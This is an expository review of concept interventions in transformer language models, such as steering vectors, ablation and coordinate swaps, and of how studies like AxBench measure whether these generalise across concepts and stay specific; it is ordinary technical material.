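# Do concept interventions inside transformers generalise across concepts and stay specific?

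## What is a concept intervention, and what would make it general or specific?

A concept intervention changes a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between its input and output, in order to alter one concept. For example, a researcher might make a model handle a prompt about France as if it were about China, or turn every conversation towards weddings. The prompt and the model's trained weights stay the same.

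Researchers use these interventions to find out how models work and to control what they do. A single striking demonstration is not enough to support either use. The method may work for the demonstrated concept and few others. The effect may also have little to do with the concept, since a large enough change to a model's activations in any direction will alter its output somehow.

### Activations as vectors

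Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. In Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, the list has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention module, which brings in information from other token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at its own position. Each module adds its output to the vector rather than replacing it. In slightly simplified notation from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a layer that receives h first computes g = h + Attn(h) and then passes on g + MLP(g).

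This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities of the next token. Since every later layer works from the same sum, changing it at a middle layer, as most concept interventions do, can affect everything computed afterwards.

Barez and colleagues define a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge", such as a dog, the colour red or words of praise. Most interventions assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in activation space (the linear representation hypothesis). If this holds, the projection of an activation onto the direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to the activation makes the model behave as though the concept were more strongly present.

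The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis holds that every concept is represented as a direction, and the weak version holds that some are. The strong version is false. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list several counterexamples, including the days of the week, which GPT-2-small and Mistral 7B arrange in a circle. The weak version is safe, but very little follows from it. As Lee and colleagues point out, evidence of a direction for one concept is no evidence of a direction for another, and a finding about one model may not hold for the next. The same label can also refer to two different concepts. For example, one study of "gender" turned "king" into "queen", while another looked at gender bias in sentences about nurses.

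A concept vector is a direction that researchers take to represent a concept. The most common way to compute one is the difference in means, which is the average activation over texts that contain the concept minus the average over texts that do not. Concept vectors can also come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns, without labels, to reconstruct activations from a few active components at a time. Each component has a direction, called an SAE feature. A third kind, the J-lens vector, corresponds to a single vocabulary token and is computed from the average effect of activations on the model's current and later outputs.

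### Why decoding a concept is not enough

Researchers can look for a concept vector by decoding. They train a probe, usually a linear classifier or regression, to predict from the activations whether a concept is present, and then take the direction that the probe relies on. High accuracy shows that the activations contain this information, but it does not show that any later computation depends on it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that many probes can reach the same accuracy along different directions, so accuracy cannot identify the direction that the model uses, if it uses any.

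*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) showed early on that a probe can detect information in BERT's final representations that the model doesn't use when predicting words. A probe identified where phrases begin with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Yet removing that information from those representations changed BERT's word-prediction accuracy only from 94.0% to 94.2%.

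A more recent case shows how a probe can go wrong. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, probed Llama-2-7B for the birth years of 8,000 people. An ordinary least-squares probe fitted the years closely, with a mean squared error of 0.067 on a scale where the years themselves have a variance of one. The researchers then replaced one person's component along the probe's direction with another person's, and checked whether the decade that the model predicted moved to match. The error was 13.7, exactly what they got by doing nothing. A ridge probe, which penalises large weights, fitted the years less well (0.25) but roughly halved the intervention error, to 7.1. (They chose the size of the penalty by its effect on interventions, so this is ridge regression at its best.)

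The reason lies in the formula for the probe's weights. Along each principal direction of the activations, the weight is

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n),

where cov is the direction's covariance with the birth year, σ² is the variance of the activations along it, n is the number of examples and λ is the penalty. Least squares sets λ to zero. A direction along which the activations hardly vary then has a tiny denominator, and a trace of chance correlation earns it an enormous weight. The probe ends up pointing at quiet directions that the model ignores.

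In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) analysed a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a 2024 model. They removed equal-sized groups of SAE features and counted how often the model's True/False answer flipped. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped 10.5% of answers on average over five runs. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 5.9%, and removing random features flipped 1.0%. Since 5.9% is well above the random rate, the probe had picked up features that affect the answer, but many of the features it weighted had only a weak effect. Only an intervention could distinguish these from the features with a stronger effect.

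### Steering, ablation and the coordinate swap

Three operations recur throughout the literature, and a toy residual stream with three entries can show how they differ. Let the activation be h = (3, 0.8, 5), and let the unit vectors v_s = (1, 0, 0) and v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0) be the concept vectors for France and China. The third entry of h stands for everything unrelated to either country. The projection of h is 3 onto the France vector and 2.44 onto the China vector.

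Steering adds a multiple of a concept vector:

h' = h + αv.

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes away from the concept. Steering towards China with α = 2 gives (4.2, 2.4, 5). The projection onto China rises by 2, as intended, but the projection onto France also rises, from 3 to 4.2, because the two vectors overlap.

Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along a concept vector:

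h' = h − ((v·h)/(v·v)) v.

Ablating France gives (0, 0.8, 5). Because the France and China directions overlap, this also reduces the projection onto China from 2.44 to 0.64, even though the ablation was meant to remove only France.

The coordinate swap deals with the overlap explicitly. Put the two vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix V = [v_s v_t] and compute

c = V†h, h' = h + V(σ(c) − c),

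where V† is the pseudoinverse of V and σ exchanges the two entries of c. The pseudoinverse finds the amounts of the two vectors that together come closest to h. In the example, 2.4 parts France and 1 part China reproduce the first two entries exactly, since 2.4 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 0.8). So c = (2.4, 1). Exchanging the entries gives (1, 2.4), and the new activation is h' = (2.44, 1.92, 5). The third entry has not moved, and the projections have traded places: 2.44 onto France, 3 onto China.

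A researcher can also multiply the change by a factor. Doubling it gives (1.88, 3.04, 5), with coordinates of −0.4 for France and 3.8 for China. This is no longer an exchange, because France's coordinate is now negative and China's is larger than France's original one.

Each operation also needs an operating point, which is the layer, token positions and strength at which the researcher applies it. The formulas don't specify any of these, and much of the disagreement about how well interventions work depends on who chose them and how.

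### Five properties that can come apart

The France example comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper on Anthropic's Claude models. The experimenters applied the same intervention to prompts such as "the capital of France is" and "most people in France speak", swapping the J-lens vector for France with the one for China. The model answered with China's capital, language and continent. Calling this a success combines at least five claims.

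*Efficacy* is how far an intervention moves the intended behaviour. On the capital prompt, it is how far the model's prediction moves from Paris to Beijing. Efficacy depends on the measure used. If Beijing climbs from the thousandth most likely token to the third, the shift in probability is large, but the model's top answer is still wrong.

*Cross-concept generalisation* means that the same method works for many concepts, with the same settings or the same rule for choosing them. Swapping France for China might succeed at a layer and strength where swapping "five" for "six" fails, and in the Claude experiments countries swapped far more reliably than number words. The condition on settings is needed because a researcher who searches for new settings for each pair until the right answer appears has shown only that a search can succeed.

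*Cross-task generalisation* means that one concept vector works in different tasks that use the concept. A method that works for every country may still work only on questions about capitals. Suppose swapping the France vector for the China vector changes the model's answer for the capital from "Paris" to "Beijing", but the model still completes "most people in France speak" with "French". Then the China vector probably promotes the word "Beijing" or encodes some link between countries and capitals, and it would be a mistake to call it a vector for China.

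*Direction specificity* means that the intended effect depends on this direction and does not follow from comparable disturbances along others. How strict the test is depends on the effect measured. If a researcher ablates France and counts it a success when the model stops answering "Paris", almost any damage to the model will pass. Getting the model to answer "Beijing" is harder to achieve by accident, though a vector for Asia in general might do it. The usual check is to compare the result with that of a null direction, one built to lack the concept, such as a random vector. In the BERT work of Elazar and colleagues, removing the directions that encode grammatical dependencies cut word prediction accuracy from 94% to 7%, but removing the same number of random directions cut it to 12%, so most of the drop was not specific to the concept. For coarse parts of speech, accuracy was 62% after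 removing the concept's directions and 90% after removing random ones, so that effect was mostly due to the concept. Researchers may define "comparable" by equalising the length of the two vectors (norm matching) or how much each changes the model's output on unrelated prompts (KL matching).

*Selectivity* means that the intervention leaves other concepts, abilities and behaviours unchanged. The swap might be specific to its direction, yielding Beijing where random directions yield nothing, but still make Beijing the capital of Germany or worsen the model's arithmetic. A swap too weak to change any answer is perfectly selective but has no efficacy. In theory, the linear picture allows an intervention to be both effective and selective. According to *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), if concepts that do not interfere with one another lie along orthogonal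 directions, moving one leaves the rest unchanged. But *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that orthogonality is "rarely perfect" in practice, and the toy vectors for France and China show what happens when directions are not orthogonal.

The literature does not use these words consistently. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) uses "specificity" to mean limited spillover into unrelated behaviours, which is selectivity as defined above. The two properties need separate names because they require different experiments. To test specificity, researchers try other directions on the same behaviour, whereas to test selectivity, they try the same direction on other behaviours.

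### Where steering came from

Arithmetic on internal representations is older than transformers. Ostermann and colleagues trace it to word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". They also trace it to image generators, where moving along one direction changes a facial expression, and to a single "sentiment neuron" from 2017 whose value controlled whether the generated text was positive or negative.

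Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) brought the idea to language models in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. Their method, activation addition, takes very little compute. They ran a model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations as it processed a new prompt. In GPT-2-XL, a model from 2019, adding a vector for weddings at the layer where it worked best raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%. Another vector, from "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" minus "The Eiffel Tower is in France", made the model write that people go to the Vatican to see the tower.

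The researchers reported that they tried different prompt pairs until they found ones that worked, and showed the best of three completions for each. They also reported failures, such as the "Love" vector, which did nothing unless they subtracted "Hate" from it. They tested for side effects on a set of factual questions, but only with the wedding vector. They wrote that steering vectors establish causality "at least in the limited set of contexts examined", which seems about right.

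Four months later, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) argued in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* that activation addition did not work consistently across behaviours or prompts. They replaced the single pair with a difference in means over many pairs. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question, but with different answer letters. They built vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and willingness to accept correction, and tested each on 50 new questions. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat model, adding the vector for accepting correction raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83. Adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60.

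Panickssery and colleagues also tested whether steering harmed the model's other abilities, using general-knowledge questions with two options each, and reported no significant harm. Most scores stayed close to the unsteered 0.63, but the worst fell to 0.57. Guessing earns 0.5 on such questions, so this drop is nearly half of the model's margin over chance.

Both papers use hand-picked concepts and tune the layer and strength on the target behaviours, so neither measures how often steering would succeed on a concept that nobody had picked in advance. Their models, Llama 2 and GPT-2-XL, are long out of date, but later work adopted both the method and these practices.

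## How do researchers define concepts and choose which ones to test?

A model's activations aren't labelled with concepts, so when a paper reports an intervention on "Paris" or "sycophancy", the concept is in practice whatever direction the researchers' procedure produced. Two procedures that start from the same word can produce very different directions. The choice of concepts also matters, because testing a method only on countries shows little about how well it would work on numbers or personality traits.

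### Ways to turn a word into a vector

Most researchers start with texts that contain the concept (positives) and texts that don't (negatives), then subtract the negatives' mean activation from the positives'. The resulting vector includes anything that differs between the two sets. Suppose the mean activation is b + c + s for the positives and b for the negatives, where b is what the sets share, c is the concept and s is an accidental difference such as tone or length. The subtraction gives c + s and doesn't separate the two. To remove s, the researcher needs negatives that share it.

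This is hard to do at scale. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares steering methods on hundreds of concepts in Gemma-2, a 2024 model family. For each concept, the positive examples were 72 answers GPT-4o-mini wrote that included the concept, and the negative examples were Gemma's ordinary answers to other instructions. The difference in means therefore contains the concept, but probably also whatever distinguishes GPT-4o-mini's writing from Gemma's. The positives also came from a single genre that suited the concept (text, code or mathematics), while the negatives came from all three.

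The negatives also set the vector's starting point. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) uses five prompts to elicit each behaviour and five to elicit "opposite or neutral behavior", each combined with 20 questions. A vector labelled "extraversion" could therefore run from introverted to extraverted if the negatives elicit introversion, or from ordinary to extraverted if they elicit neutral behaviour.

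Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, audited steering across 17 models from five families. To build each concept's vector, they used roughly three to eight sentences in Chinese and English and subtracted the average over ten neutral sentences. Some of the sentences name the concept and others only describe it, such as "the city where the Eiffel Tower stands". This makes the vector less likely to capture only the word "Paris". Their scoring is looser because it counts "Paris", "France", "Eiffel" and "French" as signs of the Paris concept, so a vector for France in general could also score well.

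Researchers can use contrasting texts to define almost any concept that people can write examples of, including styles and behaviours with no one-word name. But they need separate texts for each concept, and the definition depends partly on which texts they choose to represent the concept's absence.

A quicker method needs only a name. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the experimenters gave Claude the prompt "Tell me about {concept}", recorded the activation just before the answer, and subtracted the average of the same measurement over 100 other concepts:

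v_c = h("Tell me about c") − (1/100) Σ h("Tell me about c′").

The subtraction cancels out the wording of the prompt, and the concept's name can be any length. But the result depends on the other 100 concepts. If they were all countries, the subtraction would remove what countries have in common and leave what is peculiar to France. The vector would keep what marks France as a country if the others were a mixture of tools, animals and emotions. The prompt also makes every concept a topic of discussion, so adding the vector from "Tell me about flattery" may not make a model flatter anyone.

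An SAE first finds a set of features, each with its own direction, and another language model then writes a short description of each feature, such as "error messages related to system calls and file operations". Researchers don't have to choose the concepts in advance, so this method can find ones they hadn't thought to look for. However, *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the SAE may not contain the particular concept a researcher wants. The description can also mislead, because it summarises when a feature is active, and adding the feature's direction may have some other effect. Wu, Arora and colleagues ignored the descriptions and picked the feature that best detected each concept in labelled text, but this did not improve steering.

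Bao and colleagues use fine-tuned vectors, which they adjust by gradient descent until a set of example responses becomes more likely. This defines the concept as whatever shift produces those responses.

J-lens vectors start from the model's output vocabulary. For each layer ℓ, the experimenters measured how a small change to the activation at position t changes the final-layer activation at that position and every later one, and averaged over a thousand prompts:

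J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t.

Multiplying J_ℓ by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores gives one row for every token in the vocabulary. The row for "France" is the J-lens vector for France. Researchers don't need to collect texts about France or choose an opposite for it.

The J-lens also limits concepts to single tokens, so "blackmail" shows up only as the fragment "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". A token with two meanings has only one vector, as with "May" the month and the verb.

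An appendix to the Claude paper describes a partial remedy, the template lens. Claude writes short passages to which a given word w is the natural next word, and stops just before it. The experimenters average the activations at the final position to get μ_w, and then compute

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the activations over the passages for about 12,700 words, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. This is close to a difference in means, with a correction that shrinks directions in which activations vary a lot anyway. It works for longer names. When Claude had to give the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping the Tchaikovsky vector for the Beethoven one changed the answer from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the J-lens vectors for the names' first tokens, "tch" and "beeth", did not. The drawbacks are that each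 word takes a few hundred runs of the model and that someone has to list the words beforehand.

Two methods can produce very different vectors for the same concept. The Claude experimenters split each "Tell me about" vector into a combination of 16 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens part typically held only 6–7% of the vector's variance. They then asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping only the J-lens parts of two items' vectors put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainders, rescaled to the same size, did so in 5%. So most of the "Tell me about" vector for rugby has little effect on whether the model says "rugby", although it may well matter for something else.

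### Which activations go into the vector

After choosing a concept and a formula, researchers must still decide which activations to average. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, varied this choice and kept the rest of the procedure fixed. They used three instruction-tuned models from 2024 (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) and 20 targets, such as mentioning coffee, sounding angry or refusing to answer. To make a model use emojis, for example, they could take activations from an instruction to use emojis followed by a question, from the same text with an emoji-filled answer added, or from the answer alone. They used either the last token's activation or the average over all tokens.

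A steered answer counted as a success if a judge model found that it showed the target and was still readable. The success rates, averaged over the three models and several formulas for the vector, were:

| Source text | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Instruction, question and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

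Vectors made from the answers alone did worst, even though the answers are full of the target behaviour. Ye and colleagues conclude that the useful activations come from just before the model produces the behaviour, as it prepares to do so. To test this, they gave the models an instruction and examples about dogs, followed by an answer that breaks off at "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". Vectors taken from such points, where the next word should be "dog", did best in all three models.

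They also built vectors for 16 tasks, such as giving a word's antonym, that are complete once the answer appears. Vectors read before the answer again did far better than vectors from text that included it. This comparison is less controlled than the first, because the texts with answers lacked the instruction and examples that the other texts had, and the researchers averaged over the tokens of those texts instead of reading the last one.

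The choice of what to subtract mattered about as much. Ye and colleagues removed the instruction and the examples about dogs from the prompt, leaving the unfinished sentence about feeling less stressed, and subtracted the activation at the same final word. This cancels what the two texts share, as b cancels in the formula above. In Gemma, it raised the success rate of averaged vectors from 60.1% with ordinary negatives to 86.3%.

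These figures use the best layers and strength for each condition, which inflates all of them. In a separate check, Ye and colleagues chose the settings on one set of questions and scored the vectors on another. Vectors from the last token of the instruction and question still scored 20 to 29 percentage points higher than vectors from averaged answers, depending on the model.

So when steering fails for a concept, the cause may be where the vector was taken from. Two studies could disagree about whether "happy" is steerable because one took its vector from the end of the prompt and the other averaged over cheerful answers. This is not entirely settled, as Ye and colleagues mention an earlier study of a few persona traits that reached a different conclusion. But in the newer work on Claude, the "Tell me about" vectors and the template lens also use the activation just before the model responds.

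### What the main tests contain

Four studies supply much of the evidence on whether interventions generalise, and their concepts have little in common.

| Study | Concepts | Origin of the concepts | Choice of layer and strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu, Arora and colleagues (AxBench) | 500 descriptions of SAE features | Sampled from a public list | Fixed layers; best of 14 strengths for each concept |
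| Bas and Novak | 50 behaviours in five categories | Picked by hand | Layer 15; a range of strengths |
| Wu, Zhao and Chen | 24 concepts in five categories | Picked by hand, in 12 pairs | Chosen on other concepts |
| *Verbalizable Representations* (swap test) | 16 countries, months, animals and number words | Picked by hand | One band of layers; normal and double strength |

AxBench comes closest to a random sample. Its concepts come from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features with descriptions, mostly written by GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4o-mini. The sample can therefore represent only the concepts listed there. Wu, Arora and colleagues acknowledge that these descriptions lean towards particular words and tokens and miss more abstract ideas. Some descriptions also overlap. The larger set of 16,000 concepts includes both "terms related to programming errors and error handling" and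 "references to errors and warnings, especially related to file or access issues", so 500 descriptions may cover far fewer than 500 distinct ideas.

Every concept on this list has an SAE feature by construction, so drawing from it should have favoured SAEs. SAE features still steered less well than differences in means.

Bas and Novak chose a varied set of categories, covering formatting habits (such as double spacing), stock characters (pirates, vegan advocates), personality traits, misaligned behaviours (such as deception) and public figures. They ranked these from concrete to complex by their own judgement, and found that success varied widely between them. The public figures they mention are all famous scientists (Alan Turing, Marie Curie, Albert Einstein and Stephen Hawking), so a low score in that category may not apply to public figures in general.

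The audit tests 24 concepts in five categories: cities, people, objects, animals and abstractions. It pairs concepts, such as Paris and Tokyo, eagle and dolphin, or freedom and justice, and uses each as the comparison for its partner. About five concepts per category is enough to notice that concrete concepts steered more strongly than abstract ones, but too few to measure the difference well.

Anthropic's swap test has the narrowest set of concepts, partly because each concept needs a one-token name and several short factual questions that the model answers correctly. Countries meet both requirements, but justice and sycophancy do not.

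### How selection raises success rates

Limiting a test to prompts that the model answers correctly is reasonable, because if the model can't name a country's capital, swapping that country in will fail however good the vector is. But the test then covers the facts that the model recalls most reliably, and the result may not carry over to obscure countries. The single-token rule also favours common concepts, because words with a token of their own tend to be common.

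Researchers can also select concepts that are already visible in the activations. For the Claude paper's two-step questions, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the experimenters confirmed that the unspoken word, "spider", appeared in the J-lens before swapping it for "ant". This is a reasonable way to test whether a visible concept affects the answer, but it doesn't test concepts that the lens misses.

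The 192-trial swap test did include such concepts. Before any intervention, the experimenters measured the cosine similarity between each concept's J-lens vector and the model's activations. Countries scored highest and number words lowest, and the score predicted which swaps would work. To explain the result for number words, the experimenters suggest that Claude may handle small numbers through some other part of its activations, or that the J-lens vector for "five" may not match the model's own representation of five well.

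Dropping the low-scoring concepts would have raised the success rate without improving the method. It would be better to fix a score threshold in advance, use it to predict which new concepts will swap successfully, and count how often the predictions are right.

The other common problem is tuning. The audit tried three layers and five strengths on its smaller models, which makes 15 combinations. If a useless vector had a 5% chance of appearing to work at each combination, and those chances were independent, it would appear to work at least once with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. The true figure would be lower because neighbouring settings give similar results, but a researcher who reports the best setting for each concept will still overstate how well the method works.

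Wu, Zhao and Chen found the same problem when they searched for individual neurons that respond to a concept. They measured selectivity as the gap between a neuron's average response with and without the concept, in standard deviations. For the best neurons in one model, the gap fell from about 6 on the data used to find them to about 2 on new data.

Held-out data fixes this, but the result depends on what the researcher holds out. AxBench gives each concept ten instructions, using five to choose the steering strength and the other five to score it. This prevents the score from being inflated by a strength that happens to suit the instructions used for scoring, but the strength is still tuned to that concept. The score therefore shows how well steering works when the strength is retuned for every new concept, which Bao and colleagues say takes hundreds of sampled responses each time. They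 avoid this retuning by training the strength together with the vector.

The audit held out whole concepts. Wu, Zhao and Chen divided the 24 concepts into four groups, chose the layer and strength with the largest average effect on three groups, and scored the fourth, repeating this until each group had been held out. A good score then means that the settings carry over to concepts that weren't used to choose them. This is much closer to cross-concept generalisation, but the held-out concepts came from the same five categories (cities, people, objects, animals and abstractions) as the concepts used for tuning. To test whether the settings carry over to a new kind of concept, a researcher would have to hold out an entire category, for example by tuning on the other four and scoring the abstractions.

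### Why 192 trials are not 192 concepts

The swap test has four categories with four concepts in each. Four concepts form 4 × 3 = 12 ordered pairs, since swapping France for China is a different trial from swapping China for France. Each category has four functions, such as a country's capital or language. That makes 4 × 12 × 4 = 192 trials from only 16 concepts.

Each concept is the source in three of its category's pairs and the target in three more. It therefore takes part in 6 × 4 = 24 of the category's 48 trials, so one bad vector for "five" could spoil half the results for number words.

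A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of what this costs. If trials come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two trials in the same group, then n trials carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Take each category as a group, so m = 48, and suppose that ρ is 0.3 (an invented value). The 192 trials are then worth 192 / 15.1, or about 13. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error rises from 3.6 percentage points to about 14.

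Other large totals also come from far fewer concepts. Ye and colleagues scored 1,950 answers per model for each configuration, but these came from 20 targets. Bas and Novak's 50,000 responses came from 50 behaviours. Extra questions make the estimate for each concept more precise but don't add concepts. For this reason, Wu, Zhao and Chen computed their confidence intervals by resampling whole concepts. They repeatedly drew 24 concepts from their 24, with repeats allowed, and checked how much the average changed.

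The mix of categories also affects the average. The success rates in this table are invented, and the last three columns show the number of successes in three tests of 192 trials each:

| Category | Invented success rate | Equal mix | Half countries | Half number words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 87.5% | 42 of 48 | 84 of 96 | 28 of 32 |
| Months | 50% | 24 of 48 | 16 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| Animals | 50% | 24 of 48 | 16 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
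| Number words | 12.5% | 6 of 48 | 4 of 32 | 12 of 96 |
| Total | | 96 of 192 (50%) | 120 of 192 (62.5%) | 72 of 192 (37.5%) |

The method, the model and the rate within each category are the same in all three tests, yet the overall rate ranges from 37.5% to 62.5%.

Researchers also choose how much each target counts towards the overall score. Ye and colleagues average four families of targets with equal weight, so that the largest family does not dominate. Refusal is the only target in its family, so it makes up a quarter of the overall score. The 11 everyday words, such as "coffee" and "dog", share another quarter, or about 2% each. If every target counted equally, refusal would make up 5% of the score and the everyday words 55%. Either weighting is defensible, but readers who want to know how well steering would work for another everyday word need the score for that family alone.

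## Does one intervention method work across many concepts?

Some methods work across many concepts, but others don't. On AxBench, the largest public test, the simplest concept vectors average less than a fifth of the maximum score. The best systems trained on thousands of concepts score about half the maximum, roughly what Gemma-2-9B scores when prompted to include the concept.

### How AxBench scores an intervention

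AxBench tests every method on the same task, in which the model must answer an ordinary instruction, such as a request for a poem, and work a given concept into the answer. Wu and colleagues ran it on Gemma-2 2B and 9B, intervening at layer 10 or 20 of the 2B model and layer 20 or 31 of the 9B model. Each layer has its own list of 500 concepts, drawn from descriptions of that layer's SAE features.

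Prompting puts a short text written by GPT-4o-mini before the instruction, telling the model to include the concept. Finetuning trains the model separately for each concept, either by updating all its weights, by adding small trainable matrices to them (LoRA) or by learning a small edit to its activations (LoReFT). The other methods, which include difference in means, SAE features and ReFT-r1, each use a single direction in the model's activations. ReFT-r1 learns its direction by gradient descent from answers that contain the concept.

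GPT-4o-mini also acts as the judge. It gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept (C), for following the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The answer's score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

which is zero if any of the three ratings is zero. The final figure is an ordinary average over answers and concepts, so the maximum is 2.

An invented example shows how harsh this is. Suppose strong steering towards baseball produces ten answers, all about baseball, but eight are gibberish, so they have F = 0 and score 0. The other two are readable but clumsy, with ratings of 2, 1 and 1, so each scores 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2. The average is 0.24, even though all ten answers have a perfect concept rating.

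Now suppose weak steering adds a passing mention of baseball to five of the ten answers and leaves the rest unchanged. Those five have ratings of 1, 2 and 2 and score 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5 each, and the others score zero, so the average is 0.75. Weak steering has a quarter of the concept effect but three times the score. A low score on AxBench can therefore mean that a method has little effect on the concept, or that it has a large effect but damages the text.

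At layer 20, with the steering strength tuned separately for each concept, the methods earned:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| Full finetuning | 0.714 | – |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| SAE feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.132 | 0.186 |

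ReFT-r1 and difference in means both use one direction per concept, but ReFT-r1 scores almost three times as high on the smaller model and twice as high on the larger. Much of the weakness of difference in means must therefore come from which direction it uses, rather than from using only one.

Bao and colleagues have since greatly improved the scores of single vectors. A vector trained by gradient descent at a fixed strength of one had scored only 0.072 at layer 10 of the smaller model and 0.024 at layer 20 of the larger. When they trained the strength along with the direction, the scores rose to 0.736 and 0.821. The scores rose again, to 0.803 and 0.905, when they added the vector only to a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt and trained the model to prefer answers with the concept over answers without it. On Qwen2.5-32B, where limited resources restricted them to 100 concepts,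 this version scored 1.102, compared with 1.060 for prompting.

This is good evidence of cross-concept generalisation in the sense used here, because Bao and colleagues tuned the training settings on three concepts and kept them for the rest. It also shows that negative results can be misleading, since anyone who had stopped at 0.024 would have concluded that trained vectors don't work.

### The reply from sparse autoencoders

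The subtitle of AxBench announces that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. Defenders of SAEs have replied that the benchmark used the wrong features.

A feature that detects a concept may not steer the model towards it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) therefore gives each feature an output score, which measures whether adding the feature raises the probability of the tokens its direction most favours when multiplied directly by the model's output matrix. Dropping features with low output scores raised the average steering success of the rest, even in later layers. Bao and colleagues quote an AxBench score of 0.546 for SAEs with this kind of selection on Gemma-2-9B, nearly three times the original 0.191 and well above the score for difference in means.

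Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, also replaced the machine-written descriptions, using topic tags such as "baseball" that people had given their own posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law. For each SAE feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active, and predicted the tag if that share passed a threshold. A feature matched a tag if these predictions produced few false alarms and few misses, with false alarms weighted far more heavily. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches.

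They then steered Gemma-2-9B with these features at layers 17 and 32, and scored the answers as AxBench does. For several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, but worse than prompting. A hundred randomly chosen features with their original descriptions scored about as badly as Wu and colleagues had reported.

Jørgensen and Hansen attribute the improvement to how they selected and labelled the features. Some of it probably comes from easier concepts, since prompting also scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags. But easier concepts can't explain all of it, because on the concept rating alone, the gap between steering and prompting almost disappeared for the matched features but remained for the random ones. The matched features also steered better than random ones when both kept their original descriptions, so choosing better features helped even without better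 labels.

AxBench starts with a list of concepts and measures how well the corresponding SAE feature steers each one, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen start with the features and keep the topics that these match best. Someone who needs to steer a particular concept has to start from the concept, as AxBench does. AxBench's low score is therefore a fair measure of SAE features chosen by their descriptions, but a poor guide to the best features an SAE contains. Jørgensen and Hansen didn't compare well-chosen features with difference in means on the Stack Exchange topics, so it is unknown which works better there.

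Other work finds that the choice of features matters. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features most strongly statistically associated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer it. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the share of features that did not respond at any tested strength ranged from 2.7% at layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter model to 46% at layer 36. A benchmark that uses features from a late layer could therefore be testing many that hardly steer the model.

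### What an average hides

An average score of 0.2 on AxBench could mean that all 500 concepts steer poorly, or that 50 steer perfectly and the other 450 have no effect. These cases support very different conclusions, so the spread of scores across concepts matters as much as the mean.

Bas and Novak measured it for 50 behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4.1 rated from 0 to 100 how strongly each answer showed the intended trait. The averages for four of their five categories were:

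| Category | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

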